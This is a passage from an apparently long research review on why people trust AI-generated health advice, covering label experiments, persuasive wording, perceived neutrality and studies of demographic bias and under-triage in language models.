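Dietvorst and colleagues measured both reactions. They asked participants to compare the model with the human on a scale from 1 (the model was much better) to 5 (the human was much better). When the human was another participant, the average rating was 2.05 for weighing information consistently, which favoured the model, and 3.48 for treating each student individually, which favoured the human. The human lost this advantage when the forecasts were about states, and in the larger of the two studies participants rated the model slightly better at treating each state individually.

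People may agree that a machine is impartial and still disagree about whether to trust it. If labeling health advice as AI-generated lowers trust on average, that doesn't show that people see AI as biased, or that nobody defers to it because it seems neutral. Average trust can fall when most people trust the labeled advice a little less, even if a minority trusts it much more.

People may also worry less that a chatbot will overlook what is unique about them than they did with the AI providers they imagined in 2019. The man with the tight chest types in his age, what he ate and where it hurts, and gets a reply about those details. Longoni and colleagues' results suggest that people show little resistance to AI care that seems personal.

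### When people prefer an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often give advice more weight when they think an algorithm produced it. They asked people to make an estimate, showed them some advice and let them revise. They then calculated:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Logg and colleagues found that people relied more on advice attributed to an algorithm than on the same advice attributed to other people. In one experiment, participants guessed how heavy a man in a photograph was, saw advice of 163 pounds and could then change their guess. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice, so someone who went from 143 pounds to 152 moved 9 of the 20 pounds and scored 0.45. The average score was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed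 to other people. The results were similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs, and even how much a stranger would enjoy a dinner date. Academic researchers who tried to guess the results of the dating experiment expected the opposite.

The choice of human adviser probably explains much of the difference between Logg and colleagues' results and those of the medical studies. In their experiments the human advisers were mostly ordinary participants, while the adviser in Reis and colleagues' work was a doctor. Someone who prefers an algorithm to a stranger can reasonably still prefer a doctor. Logg and colleagues' tasks also called for numerical answers, which people may think suit a machine. Their participants had not yet seen the algorithm make a mistake, so the results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues.

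In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. The choice between an algorithm's estimate and one's own is more relevant to someone at home at night with no doctor to call. If people also prefer an algorithm's judgment to their own in medicine, they could overrely on a chatbot even if they trust doctors more than the chatbot.

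*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan gives the example of skin cancer diagnosis, where AI is at least as good as people but patients feel they need personal attention. Patients may therefore still prefer humans even if medical AI improves.

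In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020), Longoni and Bonezzi replied to critics that people weigh this resistance alongside cost and performance, and don't always reject care from AI. Someone with a modest dislike of machines could easily still ask an AI for health advice because it is free and available at midnight.

### From a lower rating to a decision

An AI label can lower people's ratings of health advice and still leave most of them willing to follow it. Suppose that 90% of people would follow a doctor's wrong advice to wait out a heart attack at home, and that willingness follows a bell curve. A drop of 0.31 standard deviations, the smallest gap in willingness that Reis and colleagues found, would leave about 83% willing to follow the same advice from an AI, so most of the overreliance would remain.

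The few behavioural measures in these experiments showed no penalty for the AI label. Reis and colleagues let participants save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers, and 18.5% of those who thought the answers came from an AI did so, compared with 19.3% of those who thought they came from a doctor. Long and colleagues found no difference in how often people clicked for more information. But clicking a link takes almost no effort and isn't the same as following advice.

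The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no preference when they only had to evaluate it. On this evidence, ratings may understate how much people discount AI when deciding whether to follow its advice.

Ratings can also overstate how much an AI adviser affects what people do, at least when the subject is charity. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a charitable donation after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or without any discussion. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations didn't differ between the groups.

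The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* describes five studies that offer the best evidence that aversion could protect the man with the tight chest. People were less willing to follow an AI when it told them their symptoms didn't need medical care, and more willing when it told them something was wrong. That difference makes sense for chest pain. It might make him hesitate over the antacid, though he could also be relieved to hear that he doesn't have to go out.

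Most label studies also use good advice. A physician checked Reis and colleagues' answers, and Long and colleagues used posts that the health agency had already published. For *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, a preregistered German experiment, a nutritional scientist screened the messages to avoid spreading misinformation. This is ethically sound, but rejecting correct advice is underreliance. A label that made people discount good and bad advice equally would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, and it wouldn't help people tell good advice from bad.

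The people in these experiments also differ from those who choose to consult a chatbot. Researchers assign panel members to read AI advice whether or not they would have sought it, but the people who distrust AI most may never open a chatbot on their own. In *Influencing public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare delivery*, 92.3% of respondents trusted a physician's diagnosis of a serious illness, while 14.6% trusted ChatGPT's. The people in that minority are presumably more likely to consult it.

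Even so, people who use AI don't necessarily prefer it to a doctor. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* studied people who had used AI to diagnose themselves. Their doctors seldom disagreed with the AI, and when they did, patients rarely sided with the AI. Most asked for an explanation or saw another doctor. This is reassuring for patients who see a doctor, but many AI users in the KFF poll never followed up with one.

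### Whether the penalty is shrinking

The penalty seems to be shrinking across consumer uses of AI in general. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. This aversion weakened over time, and in the most recent years it was close to zero for judgments of competence and performance. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, so artificial experiments may exaggerate it.

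Attitudes may be slower to change in medicine. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, an experiment from 2025, found that people still trusted doctors less even when AI only assisted them. The gap was narrower among frequent users of AI, but wider among people who said they knew a lot about it. Frequent use might make people more comfortable with AI, or people who are already comfortable might use it more. *AI aversion or appreciation?* gives another reason to doubt that familiarity reduces aversion, since aversion was stronger in countries with high internet use.

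Evidence of quality seems to help more directly. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, a 2026 study, the share of moral dilemmas for which people preferred an AI's advice rose from 27% to 47% once they could see how good the advice was. Getting several useful answers from a chatbot may have a similar effect on people who ask it about their health. If so, they could come to accept its advice as readily as a doctor's without believing that machines are neutral, and the AI label would no longer make them hesitate when the chatbot was wrong.

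## The view that wording matters more than the source

The label experiments kept the advice the same and changed only its supposed author. When someone asks a chatbot instead of a doctor, the advice changes too. A chatbot typically replies with several tidy paragraphs, while a busy doctor may send two lines. Some researchers think this difference explains more of people's trust than their beliefs about machines do. On this view, readers trust an answer because it is clear, full and confident, and they would trust it about as much if they thought a person had written it.

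If wording matters more than the source, a man with a tight chest who takes an antacid on a chatbot's advice does so because the reply reads like good advice. It mentions his dinner, explains how stomach acid can cause tightness, and tells him what to do next. He may never have wondered whether chatbots are neutral.

### When readers don't know who wrote the answer

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this view. Its three experiments involved 300 people in all. Participants saw medical answers from doctors on an online health platform and from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Physicians had graded GPT-3's answers as high or low in accuracy, and participants saw both kinds.

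In the 2024 preprint *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, participants couldn't reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the AI's accurate answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. The average trust rating was 4.26 for accurate AI answers and 3.85 for doctors' answers, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Inaccurate AI answers averaged 4.06, not significantly different from the doctors' score. Completeness ratings followed the same order.

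PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that the doctors were probably volunteering on the forum and may have aimed to be useful rather than thorough. Doctors trying to write their best answers might have scored higher. But this doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-3's accurate and inaccurate answers, which matters more for overreliance. Participants trusted the inaccurate answers only 0.20 points less.

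Participants also said they were likely to act on the inaccurate answers, and at least as likely as they were to act on the doctors' answers, though these were only stated intentions. Some of the inaccurate advice could have harmed them, and some would have sent them to a doctor unnecessarily.

A belief that machines are neutral can affect people's trust only in text they think a machine wrote. Participants who didn't know the source may have guessed, but they couldn't tell the answers apart, so they would have suspected a doctor's answer of being AI about as often as one of GPT-3's. Any extra trust in machines would therefore have raised their trust in both about equally, so the belief can't explain why people preferred GPT-3's answers when the source was hidden. It could still increase trust when people know they are using a chatbot, as they normally do, but people can overtrust a machine's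 answer without believing that machines are neutral.

Shekar and colleagues also varied what people were told about the source in an experiment. Participants trusted GPT-3's accurate answers more when they thought a doctor had given them. Experts also rated the AI's answers higher when they didn't know the source. The label did matter, but it put the AI at a disadvantage, as it did in Reis and colleagues' experiments. If people had trusted these answers mainly because machines seem neutral, crediting them to a doctor should not have increased that trust.

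### What an old model can still tell us

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and much better models have since replaced it, so its error rate can't be used to judge today's chatbots. The finding about readers is still more relevant, because they failed to notice the errors of a model that wrote less well than current ones. Someone using a chatbot now will get a wrong answer less often but will probably find it harder to spot.

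As an invented example, suppose people follow 80% of the answers they get, whether right or wrong. They would follow wrong advice on 24% of their questions if the model is wrong 30% of the time, but on only 4% if it is wrong 5% of the time. They would overrely far less often with the more accurate model, even though they were no better at judging answers. Their trust would be better calibrated on average, but it would still lack resolution, in Lee and See's sense, because it wouldn't fall when the answer was bad.

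People have continued to rate AI's medical writing highly since GPT-3. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, published between 2023 and 2025. Raters often found the drafts at least as good as clinicians' replies, and the drafts were generally longer. In hospital pilots, though, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they sent.

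Patients don't always prefer AI's wording. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, 129 emergency eye patients in Croatia compared discharge instructions written by GPT-5 and by clinicians, without knowing which was which. They found the clinicians' text more empathic, but their overall preferences were roughly balanced. This is evidence against the claim that machines always write more persuasively. It is still compatible with the view that wording matters, which implies that a clinician who writes well should do as well as a chatbot.

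### Changing the text and the label separately

Researchers can measure the separate effects of text and label by showing some people a doctor's words labelled as AI and others a chatbot's words labelled as a doctor's. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*. They took 75 questions about general health, symptoms and treatment from a public dataset, with answers by certified professionals, and had GPT-4 answer the same questions at about the same length. Two researchers compared GPT-4's answers with the professionals' and left out any that seemed harmful or off topic.

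In an online survey, 142 people read six answers each. Each person saw only professionals' answers or only GPT-4's, but half of the answers carried a "human professionals" label and half an AI label. In a laboratory study, 40 people read twelve answers each, including answers from both professionals and GPT-4 under both labels. Participants rated every answer on 13 statements, and the average rating, out of 5, was the answer's trust score.

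| Study and true author | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, professional | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| Survey, GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |
| Laboratory, professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Laboratory, GPT-4 | 3.92 | 3.78 |

In both studies, people trusted GPT-4's text more than the professionals', and they trusted both texts more under a human label. The text and the label affect trust separately, and their effects add up. In the laboratory, GPT-4's text scored 0.25 points higher than the professionals' under the human label and 0.22 points higher under the AI label. The AI label lowered trust in the professionals' text by 0.11 points and in GPT-4's text by 0.14. These drops were similar, and Sun and colleagues found no significant interaction between text and label.

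Outside experiments, most labels are accurate, so the practical comparison is between professionals' text labelled as human and GPT-4's text labelled as AI. The professionals' text scored higher in the survey (4.01 to 3.87), but GPT-4's scored higher in the laboratory (3.78 to 3.67). The label therefore had a larger effect than the wording in the survey, but a smaller one in the laboratory.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the laboratory participants noticed differences in style more than the survey participants did because they saw both kinds of text. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question is more like the survey participants, who saw only one kind. This weakens the claim that wording matters more than the source, though wording may still have some influence.

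A larger study found a bigger effect of wording. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, who read replies to imagined messages about a medication refill, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. On a five-point scale, respondents were 0.30 points more satisfied with replies written by GPT-3.5 than with replies written by physicians. They were 0.13 points less satisfied when told that AI had written a reply than when told that a clinician had. Again, the two effects did not interact, so an accurately labelled AI reply should score about 0.17 points higher than an accurately labelled human one.

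The AI replies at Duke tended to be longer and more detailed, while Sun and colleagues matched the lengths. Part of the 0.30 may therefore reflect a preference for longer replies, or for extra information that patients were right to value.

Patients in Cavalier and colleagues' study preferred messages they thought came from their clinicians, but this isn't enough to support the paper's conclusion that patients don't show automation bias. The clearest sign of that bias is following wrong advice, which the study couldn't detect because physicians had reviewed the AI replies for accuracy.

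Sun and colleagues didn't test wrong advice either. Three of the 13 statements in their trust score were about whether the answer was clearly structured, easy to understand and easy to read. A well-written answer would score higher on those statements even if readers believed it no more than a badly written one, so some of the apparent effect of wording on trust may come from the questionnaire.

The laboratory study also recorded participants' eye movements, heartbeat, skin conductance and skin temperature, which might have avoided this problem. A computer model using eye movements distinguished high-trust answers from low-trust ones 73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. But none of the bodily signals correlated significantly with trust. Sun and colleagues also interpret higher skin temperature as a sign of stress in one passage and of calm in another, so these measurements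 are largely inconclusive.

### Why polished text persuades

People tend to believe statements that are easy to take in, a quality psychologists call fluency. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) reviews experiments in which people judged statements to be truer when they appeared in an easy-to-read font. People also rated rhyming sayings as more accurate than non-rhyming versions with the same meaning. "An apple a day keeps the doctor away" would presumably convince fewer people if it didn't rhyme. Readers seem to mistake ease of reading for a sign of truth.

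Mistaking clear writing for accurate advice often does little harm when the writer is human, because a doctor who understands a condition can usually explain it clearly, and someone who is bluffing is more likely to get into a muddle. A chatbot can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Jaidka and Cai attribute this partly to how developers train and test these systems. Training favours polite, balanced language, which need not be accurate, and models score higher on standard tests for guessing confidently than for admitting uncertainty.

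Jaidka and Cai also describe a comparison of summaries of scientific papers. Readers found the scientists more credible when GPT had written the summary than when a person had, largely because GPT used simpler language. A belief that machines are neutral is unlikely to explain this result, because readers were judging the human scientists.

Readers also seem to take length as a sign of thoroughness. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of the explanations accompanying a model's answers. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answers were correct, but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

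This could make omissions especially hard to notice. Suppose the chatbot sends the man six paragraphs on indigestion, including foods to avoid and how to raise the head of his bed. The reply looks more thorough than a single line saying that he probably has indigestion, but neither mentions that pain spreading to the arm or jaw is a reason to call an ambulance. He might suspect that the single line left something out, but he may well assume that six paragraphs cover everything. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because Sun and colleagues found an advantage for GPT-4's text even at matched lengths.

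Conversation may also raise trust. Jaidka and Cai draw on research showing that people apply social rules to computers that behave like people, and so take politeness, coherence and responsiveness as signs of competence. A human-like persona may strengthen this effect. Jaidka and Cai also describe an experiment in the United States and India in which people who explored political information through a chatbot felt more confident than people who got a list of search results. Participants whose chatbot used a GPT-4o-based search system also became worse at recognising misinformation.

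*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared a text-based agent, a voice-based agent and a static online encyclopedia. Some of the information they presented was partly inaccurate. Across two preregistered experiments, people judged information more credible when it came in conversational form.

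Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, tested the idea with medical claims. They showed 405 people in Poland four short health texts as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post. Two of the texts were true, including one that said vitamin C doesn't prevent infections. Of the two false texts, one promoted drinking urine as a treatment and the other claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication.

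People generally rated the true texts as more credible than the false ones, but they found the false texts more credible when presented as a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post than as an article. The machine heuristic could explain the result for ChatGPT but not for the forum, where the supposed authors were ordinary people. A conversational format is the simplest explanation for both results, but readers may instead have trusted the forum because other users seemed to be sharing their own experience, and ChatGPT for some other reason. With only two false texts, the results may also depend on those particular claims.

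Fluency might matter less in medicine than in these general experiments. Jaidka and Cai report that people are more likely to check a chatbot's answer with an expert or another source when the stakes are high, as in medicine or law, than when they ask about trivia. But they also report that even careful users rely on fluency when they are under time pressure or emotionally strained. The man with the tight chest has a great deal at stake, which might lead him to check the answer, but he is probably also frightened and so might rely on its fluency instead.

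Polished wording could also become less persuasive as people learn to recognise it. Jaidka and Cai say that researchers don't yet know whether chatbots' stock phrases make text seem more or less trustworthy. If readers come to associate a certain tidy style with AI, the style itself may work like an AI label and lower their trust.

### Whether the style itself seems neutral

Defenders of the neutrality theory can reply that wording can itself make a source seem neutral. A chatbot's answer is usually even in tone, sets out the possibilities in order, and doesn't complain, boast or seem to be selling anything. A reader might conclude that the writer is neutral without knowing that it is a machine. Hiding the source in Shekar and colleagues' experiments ruled out beliefs about machines in general as an explanation for higher trust, but an impression of neutrality from the text could still have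 raised it.

Sun and colleagues' survey gives this reply some support. In answers to open questions about trust, respondents praised AI for its objective tone as well as its simple words and clear structure. Three of the 13 trust statements also concerned neutrality or something close to it: whether the answer was impartial, whether it was objective, and whether it contained facts rather than opinions. Sun and colleagues analysed only the average of all 13. A simple first test would be to analyse the statements separately. It would give the neutrality view some support if GPT-4's text gained mainly on impartiality and objectivity, and would favour the wording view if the g

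ains were mainly on clarity.

The reply does weaken the theory's claim about machines. If a source seems neutral because of its even tone, a doctor who writes in that tone should gain just as much trust from it. The theory would then explain trust in a style that chatbots happen to use, and the belief that machines are objective would explain much less of that trust.

A better test would vary clarity and impartiality separately. Researchers could write the same wrong advice about chest pain in four versions. The first would be clear and impartial, like an ordinary chatbot reply. The second would be just as clear but obviously biased, perhaps because the writer keeps recommending a clinic he owns. The third would be impartial but clumsy, with long sentences and no sensible order, and the fourth would be clumsy and biased.

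Comparing the clear but biased version with the clumsy but impartial one would separate the two explanations. If people follow advice because it is well written, they should follow the clear version despite the writer's interest in the clinic, but if they follow it because it seems neutral, they should prefer the clumsy version. Researchers would first have to check that the two clear versions were equally easy to read and sounded equally expert, since an obvious sales pitch can make a writer seem incompetent as well as biased. They would also need matching versions of correct advice to see whether clear writing or apparent neutrality helped people tell good advice from bad.

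Adding a label that named a doctor, an AI or nobody as the author would show whether people's beliefs about machines had any further effect. For example, readers might excuse the promotion of the clinic if they thought a machine had written it, because they assume a machine has nothing to gain. That would be good evidence for the original neutrality theory.

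## Whether people see AI as less biased than clinicians

The neutrality theory can explain why people accept a chatbot's wrong answers only if they see AI as less biased than the doctor or nurse they would otherwise ask. In polls about AI in general, many Americans say it would treat patients more fairly. But when researchers show people a particular piece of health advice, most see no such difference or think the human is more objective.

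### What people expect of AI in general

The best survey evidence that people see AI as less biased than clinicians comes from Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023), which surveyed 11,004 adults in December 2022. Seven in ten said racial or ethnic bias against patients was a problem in medicine. Of those, 51% thought using AI more to diagnose patients and recommend treatments would reduce the problem, 15% thought it would make the problem worse, and a third expected no change.

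Pew also asked the optimists to explain their view. Of this group, 36% said that AI is more neutral and consistent than people, or that human prejudice would not be involved, and another 28% said that AI isn't biased against a patient's characteristics. These answers almost exactly match the belief that the neutrality theory requires. They come from about 23% of all adults (70% × 51% × 64%), though others may share the belief, since Pew didn't ask people who saw no bias in medicine.

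Black adults were the most likely to call racial bias in medicine a major problem, at 64% compared with 27% of White adults, but they were less confident than White adults that AI would help. Among those who saw a problem, 40% of Black adults expected AI to reduce the bias and 25% expected AI to make it worse, compared with 54% and 12% of White adults.

Pew interviewed people only weeks after ChatGPT's release and asked about AI that a doctor uses rather than a chatbot that a patient consults alone. By January 2026, 42% of 1,007 adults polled by the survey firm SSRS were open to AI in their own care, down from 52% in 2024. These figures don't show whether people also came to see AI as less neutral.

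In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 35% of chatbot users said they use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Some may expect a doctor to judge them, while others would be embarrassed in front of anyone, however fair.

### A nurse, an AI nurse and ChatGPT

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, predicted that people would see advice from AI as less biased than the same advice from a nurse. In July 2025, they showed 1,502 American adults three conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. About a third thought the answers came from a licensed nurse, a third from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and a third from ChatGPT. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't say which source they had been given, so inattention is unlikely to explain the results.

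The first conversation was about chest discomfort. Some participants read advice to go straight to the emergency room. Others read that a heart attack was unlikely and that the patient should treat acid reflux, which was correct in that case but went against common sense. The second conversation was about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol. The third was about a woman freezing her eggs, with advice that was neutral, leaned conservative, or leaned liberal.

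| Average rating | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether to follow it (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The human nurse scored highest on every measure, and the two AI sources hardly differed. In the chest pain and cholesterol conversations (the first two rows), whether the advice fitted common sense mattered about as much as its source. Participants rated advice that fitted common sense 0.34 points more credible than advice that didn't, and the gap was 0.48 points for chest pain. The gap was similar for all three sources. People seem to be wary of hearing that chest pain is only reflux, whether a nurse or a machine tells them.

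Contrary to the prediction, people in the egg-freezing study saw no less bias in advice from AI than in advice from the nurse. But Landrum and colleagues asked only about *political* bias, on a scale from a strong right-wing slant to a strong left-wing one. The median answer under every version was that the advice wasn't biased at all, which left little room for the AI to seem less biased than the nurse. The question also didn't cover other kinds of bias, such as when a woman thinks her doctor dismissed her because of her weight.

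Another weakness of the scale is that opposite ratings cancel out in the average. If half the participants had seen a strong right-wing slant and half a strong left-wing one, the average would have been "not biased". This probably doesn't explain the result, because Landrum and colleagues found that the effect of the source didn't depend on how participants voted or which way the advice leaned.

Landrum and colleagues also measured bias in a broader sense but didn't report it separately. One of the four items in their benevolence scale asked whether the source was biased or unbiased. The human nurse scored about 0.6 points higher than either AI on the full scale, but people might still have rated the AI sources as less biased and scored them lower on the other three items. The data are online, so someone could check, and the result would be a better test of the neutrality theory than the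 political question was.

### People who are sceptical of medicine

The theory could still be right about a minority of people. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism with four statements, including "I understand my health better than most doctors do" and one about preferring home remedies to a doctor's. More sceptical people tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18) and the human nurse as less benevolent (−0.13). Both correlations are weak, and scepticism accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings of the AI nurse's competence.

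Landrum and colleagues consider this their most important finding and suggest that sceptics may value a machine's apparent neutrality. Two results count against that explanation. Sceptics didn't find ChatGPT any more competent (−0.04), although it is also a machine. They also didn't find the AI nurse more benevolent (0.03), and the benevolence scale includes the item on bias.

The researchers' other suggestion fits better. An AI nurse seems to have medical training but doesn't belong to the medical establishment, whereas ChatGPT lacks the training and a human nurse belongs to the establishment. The four statements also measure people's confidence in their own judgment as much as their distrust of doctors. Someone who agrees with them may simply like a source that answers questions and leaves the decision to them. The analysis was exploratory. All the advice on chest pain and cholesterol was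 accurate, so the experiment can't show whether sceptics would follow wrong advice from an AI nurse.

### A chatbot and a scientist

Researchers in Germany measured perceived objectivity more directly, with seven items such as whether the source seemed objective or subjective. In October 2023, they asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, and showed them a conversation with a chatbot called ChatAI. Half also read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data came from unknown sources and might be of poor quality.

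A warning about the data, which should weaken any assumption that machines are objective, lowered perceived objectivity by only about 0.2 standard deviations. That was less than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. More than half of the participants failed a check on whether they remembered what they had read about the data, but excluding them didn't change the result. A more specific warning might have a larger effect.

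In February 2024, the researchers gave another 1,059 adults the same information, either from ChatAI or from a human scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". Participants found the scientist more objective than the chatbot, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Participants also found the scientist more trustworthy (5.64 out of 7, compared with 5.11) and more credible (5.38 compared with 4.96).

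This is the most direct evidence against the claim that people see AI as less biased than human experts, but the comparison favours the scientist because people expect scientists to be objective, and a professor has no obvious stake in which sunscreen someone buys. Nurse Dobson also had a clean record. Neither experiment compared a chatbot with a human whom participants had reason to suspect, such as a surgeon who earns more by operating or a doctor who has already sent the patient away twice. The belief that AI is neutral might matter only in such cases, so the two experiments could have missed its effect.

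The source also seemed more objective to participants who saw the conversation unfold line by line with typing indicators than to those who saw all the text at once under headings. This was true for both the chatbot and the scientist, and the difference between formats was about as large as the difference between the two sources. The researchers had expected the static text to seem more objective because it is more machine-like.

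### Why the link between objectivity and trust doesn't show cause

In both German experiments, people who found the source objective also tended to trust it. Someone who rated the source's objectivity one standard deviation above average typically rated its trustworthiness and credibility more than 0.8 standard deviations above average. Few correlations in this field are so strong, but the correlation alone doesn't show that people trust a source because it seems objective.

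But participants rated objectivity and trust together, just after reading the text, so a good overall impression would have raised both ratings. The scales also overlap, since the trustworthiness scale included integrity, which is hard to separate from objectivity.

The causation may even run the other way, from agreement to perceived objectivity. In the first experiment, everyone read the same conversation, but people who already approved of nanoparticles in sunscreen rated the chatbot, which agreed with them, as more objective. They seem to have taken its agreement as a sign of objectivity. If that happens with health advice, the man with the tight chest could find a chatbot objective because it told him what he hoped to hear.

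To show that objectivity causes trust, researchers would have to change how objective a source seems and see whether trust changes too. The disclaimer could have done this, but its effect on objectivity was too small (a standardised coefficient of −0.09). If the whole link between objectivity and trustworthiness (0.84) were causal, the disclaimer's coefficient on trustworthiness should have been about −0.08. It was −0.06, which fits that prediction but is also too small to distinguish from zero. Randomly assigning people to a scientist or a chatbot doesn't isolate the effect of objectivity either, because the two differ in many other ways.

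Questionnaires on the machine heuristic raise a similar doubt, because they may partly measure a readiness to see any source as objective. In the experiment by Jung and colleagues, believers in the heuristic rated sources higher in general, though in Sundar and Kim's study believers favoured only the machine.

One remedy would be to ask the same questions about machines and doctors and subtract one score from the other. Someone who rates the chatbot 4 out of 7 for fairness and her doctor 2 has a reason to prefer the chatbot, while someone who rates both 6 has no such reason. An ordinary machine heuristic scale would nevertheless give the first person the lower score.

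### Whether AI answers depend on who the patient is

People who think AI is neutral might be right. Researchers test whether a model is neutral by giving it the same medical case several times, changing one detail that shouldn't matter, and checking whether its advice changes.

The largest such test found a great deal of bias. Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that varied the patient's social background, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients. They recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients, and advanced scans more often for high-income patients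 than for low- or middle-income ones.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found almost no such bias in the models it tested. Pain treatment is a useful area to test because doctors have a poor record there. The paper cites evidence that American clinicians undertreat pain in patients from racial and ethnic minorities. In one emergency department study it describes, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men with similar pain scores.

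Young and Matthews gave 17 models cases of pain in which the patient was a man or a woman of one of four races. Some versions stated the patient's identity, and others only hinted at it with a name, in case the models avoid bias only when race is mentioned openly. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons between patients showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. Pain severity ratings matched to within one point out of ten. The opioid results were less precise, and the smaller study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

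The models differed far more from one another. The same White male patient got the higher opioid dose in 6% of answers from one setup and 93% from another, although differences in software and prompt format may explain part of the gap. A patient who believes AI is impartial about how much pain relief he needs could get opposite advice from two chatbots.

Random variation may explain some of the bias that earlier tests reported, because models often change their answers even when the question stays the same. Young and Matthews cite a study in which six models changed their decisions on 2.5% to 23.7% of repeats. If a model changes 10% of its answers when researchers swap the patient's gender, much of that could be noise. But noise wouldn't consistently shift one group's answers in the same direction, so it can't account for Omar and colleagues' results. The tests covered different models and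 different subjects, and the difference in subject is a likelier explanation than noise, since a model could be fair about pain and still be too quick to suggest a mental health assessment.

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, the consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, according to the abstract in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the patient's race and gender made no significant difference to how urgently the system told them to seek care. But the system's advice wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, so advice can be unsafe even when it is similar across race and gender.

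Few studies give doctors and AI models the same test. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten physicians and five models. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the case in a more colourful or more anxious tone. The best-known model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken. It was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases (91.7% versus 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the patient used colourful language.

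Gourabathina and colleagues then looked only at cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the rewriting. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points, and two other models lost 13 points or more. The physicians barely changed, but selecting the cases this way nearly guaranteed that. The result shows that models sometimes change their advice when doctors wouldn't, but not how often the reverse happens.

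Bias can also favour groups that people usually discriminate against. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) describes a test in which models helped choose a physician. Names that sounded female, Hispanic, South Asian or Black gained one to three percentage points over White male names.

A model can also treat all patients alike and still overlook the same things doctors do. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, had seven models choose which preventive measures to discuss with a patient, and compared their choices with those of 137 physicians surveyed in 2017. The rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.83. On questions that divided the physicians, 38% of them gave priority to advice on diet, exercise or weight, compared with only 8.8% of the simulated doctors the models played. Some of the overall similarity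 came from the study's design, because Avnat and colleagues told the models to act as doctors like those in the survey and to follow the guidelines of the time. Those instructions don't obviously explain why the models neglected lifestyle advice even more than the physicians did. Someone who asks AI for an independent second opinion may get one much like their doctor's.

### Whether AI answers depend on what the user thinks

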